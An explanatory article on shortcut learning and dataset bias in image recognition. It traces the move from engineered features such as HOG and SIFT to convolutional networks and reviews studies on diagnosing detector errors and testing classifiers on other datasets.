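# Shortcut learning in computer vision, before and after learned features replaced engineered ones

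## How image recognition moved from engineered to learned features

Image recognition is the task of having a computer label an image, for example as "horse" or "pedestrian". Comparing raw pixel values works badly because the same object produces very different values when the light, camera or pose changes. Recognition systems therefore convert each image into features and classify those. Features are numerical descriptions that should be similar for images of the same kind of thing. Until about 2012, most features were engineered, meaning that researchers wrote the rules for computing them. Since then, most systems have used learned features, whose rules come from training on data.

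Over the following decade, researchers found that systems with learned features often classified images correctly by relying on something other than what they were meant to recognize, such as the background of a photograph or a marker that a hospital had left on an X-ray. Some of the older systems had done the same.

### The engineered pipeline

A typical system from around 2010 described many small patches of an image, pooled the descriptions into one vector (a list of numbers), and ran a trained classifier on that vector.

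Many teams described the patches with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. SIFT lays a 4 × 4 grid over a patch and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. That gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch. HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, applies much the same idea to a whole window of the image, and developers used it mainly to detect objects such as pedestrians.

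An image can yield thousands of SIFT descriptors, and the number varies between images, so the system has to pool them. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004), Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a method from text search. The developer groups descriptors from many training images into clusters and treats each cluster as a "visual word". For a new image, the program replaces every descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. The counts don't record where in the image each descriptor came from. Most of the strongest engineered systems later used Fisher vectors, which keep more detail by summarising how an image's descriptors differ from a fitted mixture of typical descriptors.

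The last stage was usually a linear support vector machine (SVM). It multiplies each entry of the image's vector x by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. If the score w · x + b is above zero, the SVM assigns the image to the category. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the labelled examples fall on the correct side of zero, with as wide a margin as possible. For a thousand categories, the developer trains a thousand SVMs and compares their scores.

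Engineered systems also learned from data. A person designed the descriptor, but the training images determined the visual words and the SVM's weights. If most training images of one class share an irrelevant pattern, and the descriptor records that pattern, the SVM can give it a large weight. Such a pattern is a spurious cue, an image property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

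### One HOG cell, worked through

The arithmetic of HOG is simple enough to do by hand. This version follows Tomasi's lecture notes, *Histograms of Oriented Gradients*. The program divides a grey-scale window into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. At each pixel, it subtracts the left-hand neighbour from the right-hand one and the lower neighbour from the upper one. These two differences form the gradient, an arrow with a length and an angle. The program folds all angles into the range from 0° to 180°, so a change from dark to light counts the same as a change from light to dark. It then splits each pixel's gradient length between the two nearest of nine bins, centred every 20° from 10° to 170°, with more going to the nearer bin.

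Take three of the 64 pixels in a cell and ignore the rest:

| Pixel | Right minus left | Upper minus lower | Length | Angle | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 39 | 40 | 77° | 26 to the 70° bin, 14 to the 90° bin |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0° | 15 to the 10° bin, 15 to the 170° bin |
| C | 0 | −20 | 20 | 90° | 20 to the 90° bin |

Pixel A lies 7° from one bin centre and 13° from the next, so it is split 65% to 35% between them. Pixel B lies midway between the last bin and the first, because the scale wraps around. The cell's histogram is (15, 0, 0, 26, 34, 0, 0, 0, 15).

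The program then normalises the histograms. It joins those of 2 × 2 neighbouring cells into a block of 36 numbers and divides each number by the block's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). This preserves the relative strength of edges within the block. If the other three cells are blank, the length is 47.8, and the cell's histogram becomes (0.31, 0, 0, 0.54, 0.71, 0, 0, 0, 0.31). Doubling the image's contrast doubles both the entries and the length, so the result stays the same. Adding 50 to every pixel also changes nothing, because the histograms depend only on differences between pixels. But if a neighbouring cell holds a strong edge, with a single entry of 100, the length rises to 110.8 and the 0.71 drops to 0.31.

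Blocks overlap, so most cells appear four times, each time with a different normalisation. A window of 128 × 64 pixels has 15 × 7 blocks, which gives 15 × 7 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers. The program scales this vector to length one, caps its entries at 0.2 so that a few strong edges don't dominate, and scales it again.

HOG discards colour, absolute brightness, overall contrast, and the exact position of an edge within its cell. It also discards which side of an edge is lighter, although VLFeat's tutorial *HOG features* covers a later variant that keeps this. These losses are deliberate because, as Tomasi explains, a good feature for finding pedestrians removes irrelevant information, such as the colours of clothing. The designer decides in advance what is irrelevant, and later stages cannot recover the discarded information.

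### Convolutional networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

A convolutional network (CNN) starts from the pixels and learns the features along with the classifier. The best-known early example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Its first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 363 weights. The program moves each filter across the image four pixels at a time. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is a map of where the image matches the filter. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the map less sensitive to small shifts.

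The second layer applies 256 filters to those maps, and three more convolutional layers follow. The network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The second of these reduces the image to 4,096 numbers, which serve the same purpose as the Fisher vector in the older systems. The last uses them to give a probability for each of 1,000 categories.

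The network learned its filters during training; nobody wrote them by hand. In slides for a 2012 workshop, Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that all of the filters started as random noise. The training program compared the network's output with the correct label, worked out how a small change to each of the 60 million weights would affect the error, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. It went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

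The first-layer filters came to respond to edges of particular orientations and widths, and to blobs of colour. The edge filters resemble those the designers of SIFT and HOG had written by hand, while the colour filters detect information that HOG discards. People still made important choices. For example, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on randomly shifted crops, mirror images and copies with altered lighting colour, because none of these changes alters what an object is.

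AlexNet competed in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and 150,000 test images. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the five categories a program named. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, explains that programs could name five categories because each image carries one label even when it shows several objects. A program should not lose points for also naming an apple in an image labelled "strawberry".

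The winning entries in 2010 and 2011 used engineered features and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. For 2012, ImageNet (2012) reports that AlexNet had an error of 16.4% with the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra images. The best engineered entry, from the University of Tokyo, combined Fisher vectors computed from SIFT and three other descriptors, and had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's 16.4% is the fairer comparison because it used only the supplied data, though it is still an average over five networks. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the contest's validation images, eight points lower than the Tokyo entry's error.

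The field switched to deep learning quickly. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The same paper quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, recalling that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before 2012. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all did in 2014, when the winning entry had an error rate of 6.7%.

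### What a shortcut is

The contest used an in-distribution test, meaning that the organisers had collected the held-out test images in the same way as the training images. A low error on such a test shows that the rule a program has learned works on images of that sort, but it doesn't show what the rule is.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. They sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule from images to labels. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the one inside that contains the rules that also pass the in-distribution test. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which keeps working when conditions change. A rule that fits the training data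 but fails the in-distribution test has overfitted, while a shortcut passes that test but is not the intended solution.

Researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have separated the training images, since the moons were smaller. The table compares five possible rules and includes two external tests, which use images collected in a different place or way from the training images.

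| Rule | Training images | In-distribution test | External test: positions mixed | External test: sizes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memory of the training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

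The in-distribution test cannot separate the last three rules. Each external test exposes only the shortcut whose cue it disturbs, so a model may pass one and still depend on a different shortcut. The definition also involves judgement. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People know that shape is the right answer for the stars and moons and position is the wrong one, but nothing in the training images indicates this.

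They also point out that the phenomenon is older than deep learning and has also been called dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Berlin that, around 1904, seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse correctly tapped the number shown on a card in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody present did. The horse was reacting to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the right count. When large blinders hid the questioner, it got 6% of answers right. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model reaches the right answer through a spurious cue.

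### Two claims about the change

Two claims about the move to learned features need testing against cases: that it made failures harder to diagnose, and that developers could not have anticipated them.

The claim about diagnosis rests on the fact that a person can work out on paper what a HOG cell records and loses, but can't do the same for a network by reading through its 60 million weights. But the classifiers in engineered systems also had many trained weights. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry, as its team described it to ImageNet, turned each image into two Fisher vectors of about 135,000 entries each and trained one SVM per category on the pair. A spurious cue in those SVM weights would be no easier to spot by eye than one in a network's weights. Whether engineered features make a fault easier to diagnose therefore depends largely on whether the fault lies in the descriptor or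 in what the classifier learned from the data.

Knowing when someone found a fault helps in judging whether it could have been foreseen. A developer can find it before training by examining the images and how people collected them. Testers can find it in a finished model before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, people discover it in use, when wrong answers may already have done harm. The date of discovery is not conclusive, because a fault found in use may have been visible in the training images all along.

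Predicting a kind of failure is also much easier than predicting which cue the network will use. The network that sorted stars from moons was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position, so an engineer could have predicted that it might rely on position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut. But the engineer would have had to look at the training images to predict that the network would associate stars with the top right and bottom left corners.

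## A car detector that fired on water: diagnosing failures of HOG

In 2013, HOG was the most widely used set of features in object-detection research. A car detector that used it gave a high score to a patch of sea water. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) set out to explain why in *HOGgles*. They wrote that researchers often could not explain such errors, with some blaming the features, others the training images and others the learning algorithm.

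### The detector and its mistake

A detector has to find every object of a category in a photograph and draw a box around each one. The detector that failed was a deformable parts model. For each category, it has a HOG template of the whole object and several finer templates of its parts. Each template is a set of SVM weights for the HOG values. The detector slides the templates across the image at many sizes, adds up their scores, and subtracts a penalty when the parts lie far from their usual positions. It reports an object where the total is high.

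The training photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with boxes drawn around objects in 20 categories. A detection counts as correct if the intersection of its box and the true box has at least half the area of their union. To score a detector, testers rank its detections by confidence and work down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) averages the precision over the levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

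Besides the car detection on sea water, Vondrick and colleagues found chair detections on buses and person detections on cherries among the most confident false alarms. These counted as errors on the benchmark's own test, so they were not shortcuts in the strict sense. Researchers caught them before they could harm anyone, but the cause was hard to identify.

### Turning a descriptor back into a picture

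A person can't look at thousands of HOG values and recognise a car. Vondrick and colleagues therefore converted descriptors back into images, a process called feature inversion. Write φ(x) for the HOG descriptor of an image x, and y for the descriptor to invert. The program looks for the image whose own descriptor comes closest to y:

φ⁻¹(y) = argminₓ ‖φ(x) − y‖²

Many images share nearly the same descriptor, so no formula can run HOG backwards. The group tried improving an image step by step and got poor results, because HOG is sensitive to noise and the search kept stopping at images that small changes could not improve. (*See the Difference*, as a 2015 paper is titled, later computed HOG's gradients directly and improved on earlier inversions.)

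Their solution was a pair of dictionaries. One, U, holds about a thousand small image patterns. The other, V, holds the HOG pattern that goes with each of them. The method assumes that the same coefficients α describe both an image and its descriptor:

x = Uα and y = Vα

To invert y, the program first finds the coefficients that best rebuild the descriptor from HOG patterns, and then applies them to the image patterns:

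φ⁻¹(y) = Uα*, where α* = argmin_α ‖Vα − y‖² subject to ‖α‖₁ ≤ λ

The condition on the right limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which leaves most of them at zero. If a descriptor is well matched by 0.8 times the twelfth HOG pattern plus 0.3 times the fortieth, the recovered picture is 0.8 times the twelfth image pattern plus 0.3 times the fortieth. The program learns both dictionaries together from about a million image patches, by minimising the error in rebuilding each patch plus the error in rebuilding its descriptor. Training takes a few hours, and each inversion takes less than two seconds.

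The inverted descriptor of the sea water looks like a car. For every other top false alarm that the group inverted, the picture also resembled the object that the detector had reported. *Teaching computers to see*, an MIT News article, described a photograph of a plane above a forest in which a standard detector reported a person. The inverted descriptor looked like a woman at a vanity mirror.

Another inversion shows how HOG can bring out misleading detail. The original photograph shows a man in a dark room with nothing visible behind him, but a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear in the inverted picture. HOG normalises contrast within each small block, so faint edges in the dark count as much as strong edges in the light.

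Inversions are imperfect evidence, however, because they can show things that HOG did not record. When the group trained the dictionaries on colour photographs, the program often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not record colour. The colour came from regularities in the training photographs, and some of the resemblance to a car could have come from them too. The inversions also lose fine detail, and a slower method that took days per image recovered more of it.

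### Putting people in the classifier's place

Vondrick and colleagues then measured how much of the error came from HOG. They took about 5,000 windows per category from the detector's most confident detections. About 20% of these windows contained the right object. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw only the inverted HOG pictures and judged whether each showed, for example, a chair. Twenty-five people judged each window, and the group averaged their answers to score it. For chairs, the group repeated the test with the original pixels.

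| Category | People, HOG pictures | Detector | People, original pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | not tested |

The figures are average precision on this selection of windows, so they are not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

The chair results are the strongest evidence against HOG. People beat the detector by 0.45 when they saw the pixels, but by only 0.12 when they saw HOG pictures. Converting pixels to HOG pictures therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap, and that step involves no classifier. The group treated people as close to an ideal learning algorithm and concluded that the detector was probably near the limit of what HOG allows.

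The other categories fit that conclusion less well. For cats, people did much better than the detector with the same HOG descriptors, so the descriptors contained useful information that the detector did not use. Vondrick and colleagues acknowledged that cats had the most room for improvement. For cars and persons, the detector did better than people, so people were not ideal learners either. The group called the car result a tie and attributed the person result to a human tendency to see people in abstract drawings.

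### Would more data have helped?

The group expected these false alarms to persist even with more training images or a better learning algorithm. The classifier receives only the HOG descriptor φ(x), so if a patch of water and a car have the same descriptor, every classifier gives them the same score. More training images can change the classifier's weights but can't restore the information HOG discarded.

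The argument is conclusive only if the descriptors are identical. Tatu, Lauze and colleagues studied that case in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor* (2011), altering one photograph until it had the same HOG description as a different one but still looked like itself to a person. This worked when the HOG patches barely overlapped, and less often as the overlap grew. The usual form of HOG has overlapping blocks, which makes exact matches harder to produce. *HOGgles* showed that the water resembled a car, not that their descriptors were identical, so a better classifier might still have separated them.

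Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, directly tested the effect of more training data. They collected 81,075 labelled objects in 11 PASCAL categories, compared with 6,167 in the standard set, and trained sets of rigid HOG templates on increasingly large subsets. The gains soon became very small. Extrapolating from motorbikes, the category with the steepest learning curve, they estimated that reaching an average precision of 95% would take about 10¹² examples.

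That supports the prediction about data, but the same study counts against the prediction about algorithms. In face detection, rigid HOG templates reached an AP of 76% with 900 training faces, and a deformable parts model reached 79%. Another parts model, trained with hand-marked facial landmarks, reached 91% with fewer than 200 faces. All three used HOG, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the apparent ceiling did not come from the features alone. Their averages don't show whether a better model would have rejected the sea water in particular.

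Vondrick and colleagues had also predicted that better features would bring large gains, and they were soon proved right. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) kept a linear SVM for each category but computed the features with a convolutional network much like AlexNet. On PASCAL VOC 2010, their detector's mean AP over 20 categories was 53.7%, against 33.4% for the deformable parts model. AP rose from 27.0% to 69.9% for cats, from 49.7% to 60.0% for cars, from 47.7% to 58.1% for persons and from 17.2% to 27.9% for chairs.

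The new system also chose its candidate boxes differently, but that explains little of the gain, because an older system that chose boxes the same way and used SIFT-based visual words scored 35.1%. The training data are harder to rule out as a cause, because the network had first learned its features from the ImageNet contest's photographs. So more data did help once a system could use them to improve the features.

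### Sorting errors and replacing stages

Bizarre false alarms attract attention, but they may not be typical. Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, sorted a detector's most confident false alarms into four types. For each category they examined as many top detections as there were real objects. The deformable parts model's errors on cars divided as follows:

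| Type of false alarm | Meaning | Share for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Poor localisation | The box overlaps a real car too little, or repeats an earlier detection | 53% |
| Similar object | The box is on another vehicle | 21% |
| Dissimilar object | The box is on some other labelled object | 6% |
| Background | The box is on none of these | 20% |

A car detection on an empty patch of sea counts as a background error. Removing every background error would have raised the AP for vehicles by only about 0.04, and Hoiem and colleagues concluded that egregious errors were rare.

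Their sorting identifies the type of each error, but its cause still has to be interpreted. Some of the confusions do suggest a problem with HOG. The bottle detector often picked out people, whose outlines are similar, and Hoiem and colleagues suspected that gradient histograms were too coarse to separate cows from horses. Many localisation errors have another source. A box around a cat's face is correct only if the rest of the cat is hidden. The contents of the box are the same whether or not the body is visible, so even a perfect description of them would not show whether the box is correct.

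The method needs only a detector's output and the correct labels, so it works with any kind of features. Girshick and colleagues applied it to their convolutional system and found that poor localisation was the most common error there too. They significantly reduced these errors by adding a step that adjusts the boxes.

Devi Parikh and Lawrence Zitnick looked for causes of failure by replacing parts of a system with people. They called this approach human debugging, and Vondrick and colleagues adapted it. Their first study, *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2010), gave people and ten standard classifiers the same feature values. People saw the values as abstract coloured grids, so they couldn't use their knowledge of what objects look like. They did consistently worse than the best classifier, and their accuracy stopped improving after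 four to sixteen training examples. In the machine experiments, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did.

The second, *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (Parikh and Zitnick, 2011), divided a parts-based detector into stages and had people take over one or more at a time. When people labelled small grey-scale patches as heads, torsos, legs and so on, AP on 100 PASCAL images rose by as much as 0.24. Having people remove duplicate boxes and use the context of the whole image raised AP by up to 0.15. Having them judge the spatial arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference. The weakest stage was therefore part recognition, for which the detector relied on HOG.

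Another result supports the case against HOG without relying on inversion. Human viewers detected people about as well in grey-scale images as in colour, but much less well when they saw only normalised gradients, which are roughly what HOG retains.

Parikh and Zitnick note that their analysis of replacing stages treats the stages as independent, although a good spatial model matters more when part detection is weak. Another difficulty is that the result depends on how people see the data. *Human-Debugging of Machines* reports that people classified one set of feature values correctly 34% of the time when the values were shown as coloured bars, and 50% when they were shown as a heat map. The test in *HOGgles* has the same problem, because a low score for people may mean either that HOG lost the information or that the picture didn't show it.

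### How transparent was the old pipeline?

Before inversion, researchers usually inspected HOG through a glyph, a diagram that draws short strokes in each cell for the edge directions found there. Nearly every object detection paper of the time included glyphs. Vondrick and colleagues tested how well people could read them, using 2,000 windows that each showed an object from one of the 20 PASCAL categories, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Mechanical Turk workers named the right category for 19.1% of the glyphs, and MIT PhD students in computer vision did so for 23.3%. With the paired-dictionary pictures, the workers' accuracy was 38.3%.

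The full results appear in the journal version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015). The students recognised two thirds of the television monitors but none of the sheep or sofas. Bicycles were an exception, because workers recognised them better from glyphs than from the inverted pictures, probably because of the circular wheels.

HOG's rules had been public since 2005. Anyone who knew them could list what HOG discards, but could not tell from that list that a particular patch of sea would resemble a car in HOG features. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told MIT News that when a HOG system failed, people had stared at their code and numbers and thought, "I have no idea".

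The engineered pipeline had one advantage for diagnosis. HOG computes the same descriptor whatever the training images are, so researchers could study it separately from the data and the classifier. If HOG discards the difference between two images, the fault exists before training begins. A convolutional network learns its features from the training images, so a fault in its features may come from the data.

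Inversion can also be applied to learned features, because the program learns its dictionaries from pairs of images and descriptors without using the rule that connects them. In the journal version, Vondrick and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and recovered blurry pictures that kept the rough shapes and colours of the originals.

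## Classifiers that could name the dataset: a warning from 2011 and its later tests

When the test images share the peculiarity that causes a fault, the score stays high and the fault can go unnoticed, unlike the car detection on sea water. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) looked for such faults in systems with engineered features, a year before AlexNet. They began with a game of naming the dataset a photograph came from.

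If image datasets sampled the visual world as broadly as most of their creators wanted, a photograph would carry few signs of its source. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 training images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, and trained a linear SVM to name the source. They tried four simple image descriptors, including counts of visual words built from HOG. The best classifier was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

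Some of the classifier's success is unsurprising, since one dataset may hold mostly city scenes and another single objects. "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from photographs in five datasets. The classifier named the correct dataset for 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. The most easily classified cars differed in small ways between datasets. Caltech-101 often showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

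### Testing on other people's photographs

If a classifier can name the dataset an image came from, the features contain information about the source, but a car detector might not use it. To find out whether detectors do, Torralba and Efros used six datasets that had boxes around cars and people. They trained detectors (HOG with a linear SVM) and whole-image classifiers (visual words with a non-linear SVM) on each dataset, then tested them on all six. The table gives the average precision, averaged over the six training sets.

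| Task | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Finding images that contain a car | 53.4% | 27.5% |
| Detecting cars | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| Finding images that contain a person | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Detecting persons | 71.1% | 45.6% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. The car detector trained on Caltech-101 scored 100% on that dataset and 22.2% on the others, while the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 62.1% to 59.4%. PASCAL's person detector did slightly better on the other datasets, because some of them are easier. Keeping the test images fixed and changing the training set gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier trained on ImageNet found cars with an AP of 57.4%, and the best of the others, trained on PASCAL, reached 43.9%.

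They also worked out an exchange rate between datasets. Write APᵢⱼ(n) for the score on dataset j after training on n examples from dataset i. The value α of an example from i is then the number that satisfies

APⱼⱼ(n) = APᵢⱼ(n/α)

Examples from each dataset were worth less on another dataset's test than on their own. For LabelMe cars on the PASCAL test, α was 0.26, so it took about four LabelMe cars to replace one PASCAL car. Accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so even a modest improvement needs about ten times as many. Improving on a detector trained with PASCAL's 1,250 cars would therefore take about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

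### Kinds of dataset bias

Torralba and Efros named four likely causes and suggested remedies for three of them.

| Bias | How it arises | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Collectors prefer certain kinds of image | Keyword searches return only particular types of picture | Use several search engines and countries, or have crowd workers label a large unsorted collection |
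| Capture | Photographers take similar pictures of the same kind of object | Almost all mugs on Google Image Search had the handle on the right | Mirror, shift and crop the images |
| Category, or label | Labellers use different names for the same thing | "Grass" and "lawn" | None |
| Negative set | The images without the object don't represent the rest of the world | Non-cars in PASCAL differ from non-cars elsewhere | Add negatives from other datasets, and search for images that standard algorithms get wrong |

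Torralba and Efros thought that negative-set bias received the least attention. To test for it, they kept the test cars from each detector's own dataset but drew the non-cars from all six datasets instead of one. AP fell from 67.6% to 53.8% for SUN09, from 62.4% to 51.3% for LabelMe and from 56.3% to 47.1% for PASCAL. It did not fall for ImageNet, which they attributed to the variety of ImageNet's negatives.

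A negative set can also be too small to show a classifier which part of the picture matters. Torralba and Efros gave the example of boats. Nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so a classifier could find boats by finding water, unless the negatives include many rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They did not test this, because it would have needed a huge amount of labelled data. But they had identified a likely spurious cue and a remedy before the switch to learned features, and later researchers measured the same reliance on backgrounds in animal recognition.

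They also considered whether the algorithms were to blame for learning the peculiarities of a dataset along with the objects, but were reluctant to blame them entirely. If every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. They mainly recommended that creators run these tests on a new dataset early, instead of discovering its biases years after release.

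### The same tests with learned features

Convolutional networks raised the hope that better features would solve the problem. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used the values in its late layers as features to describe any image. They asked whether these features could "undo the domain bias" by capturing what an image shows instead of the look of a particular dataset. Encouragingly, the features separated indoor from outdoor pictures well on SUN-397, a different collection of scenes.

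Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested that hope directly in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They ran the 2011 experiments on twelve datasets, some of them the same, and described every image both by counts of 1,000 visual words made from SIFT and by DeCAF features. In the naming game, the SVM identified the source dataset much better with DeCAF. DeCAF also did better when the group used only the 40 object classes that four of the datasets shared, so a different choice of objects doesn't explain the result. With SIFT, the SVM mixed up many pictures from ImageNet and Caltech-256. The group found these mistakes understandable from how the pictures looked, given the white backgrounds and standard poses typical of Caltech-256, but the SVM avoided them with DeCAF.

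For the external tests, the group trained classifiers for cars and cows on each of four datasets. The clearest results come from two of them, ETH80 and MSRCORID, whose pictures mostly show a single object. The table gives the percentage by which a classifier's mean AP on the other three datasets fell below its AP on the dataset it was trained on.

| Training images | Drop with SIFT | Drop with DeCAF |
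|---|---|---|
| Cars, ETH80 | 83.4% | 51.3% |
| Cars, MSRCORID | 86.8% | 49.0% |
| Cows, ETH80 | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Cows, MSRCORID | 82.0% | 78.2% |

The improvement for cars came largely from transfer between ETH80 and MSRCORID. A classifier trained on ETH80's toy cars scored about 25% on MSRCORID with SIFT and 90.9% with DeCAF. On SUN, where cars appear within whole scenes, its score rose only from 9.1% to 24.0%.

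Whether the learned features made matters worse for cows depends on the measure. With SIFT, the ETH80 cow classifier had an AP of 29.8% on its own dataset and about 2% on the others. With DeCAF it had 90.1% and about 7%. It improved everywhere, and the percentage drop hardly changed, but the gap between home and elsewhere grew from 28 points to 83. Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on that gap:

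CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own AP − mean AP elsewhere)/100))

A CD of 0.5 means no gap, and for these cows CD rose from 0.57 to 0.70. The numbers are rough because each classifier trained on 30 cows and each test set held 18.

Their explanation was that features that capture more detail can help a classifier recognise an object in unfamiliar photographs, but can also capture more of what is peculiar to one dataset. Negative-set bias also persisted with DeCAF. When the group drew all the non-cows in the test from the training dataset, the MSRCORID drop with DeCAF shrank from 78.2% to 41.3%.

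An existing method for removing dataset bias splits each dataset's classifier into weights common to all datasets and weights specific to that dataset, then uses only the common weights on new images. This usually worked better than training one SVM on all the images together when the features were SIFT, but usually worse with the richer DeCAF features.

### A new test set for ImageNet

Torralba and Efros compared datasets that different people had built for different purposes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when the difference between datasets is as small as possible. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by following the original procedure, using the same website, photographs from a similar period and the same kind of crowd workers. They used it to test dozens of convolutional networks and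 one system based on Fisher vectors. The table gives the share of images each system classified correctly with its first answer.

| System | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The engineered system lost about as many points of accuracy as the networks did, but this was 31% of its original accuracy, compared with 22% for AlexNet and 13% for PNASNet. Recht and colleagues had to write their own Fisher vector program, and its top-5 accuracy was 17% below the result published in 2012, so it is only a rough stand-in for the best engineered systems.

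The drop also turned out to be a poor measure of shortcuts. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets using the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image fitted its label, but with only about ten workers per image, each share was a noisy estimate. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the pool of candidate photographs contained many unclear ones, so a candidate with a high share was often an unclear picture that had scored well by luck. When they showed each image to 40 new workers, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop unexplained, give or take 1.5. Most of the drop, for both kinds of features, therefore came from harder pictures.

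### Naming the dataset among billions of images

By the 2020s, researchers were training networks on collections far larger and more varied than those of 2011. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the dataset-naming test on three of them: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million web images) and DataComp (a billion web images). They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images from each. It correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

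The result can't be compared directly with the 39% from 2011, which came from twelve datasets and far fewer training images. But it also held for older and much smaller networks. AlexNet reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. It held for other collections too, with accuracy above 62% for every combination of three datasets from a pool of six. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three false datasets. A network could memorise which training image belonged to which dataset, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

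Liu and He suspected that the network was telling datasets apart by traces of image compression or colour processing, so they retrained it on images with distorted colours, added noise or blur. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and they concluded that the network used more than such traces.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, went further by removing one type of information at a time. Their network trained for less time and reached 82.0% on the original images. For each row below, they trained a new model on converted images.

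| What the model received | What the conversion removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines of objects | Colour, texture and object names | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | Colour, texture and object names | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | Colour and texture | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | The whole picture | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | All shapes and objects | 52.2% |
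| One average colour per image | Everything else | 48.5% |

No single cue accounts for the result, since every conversion left accuracy well above 33.3%. Zeng and colleagues also described the differences in words. YFCC has darker pictures and more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. They traced part of this to DataComp's creators keeping images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show one central object.

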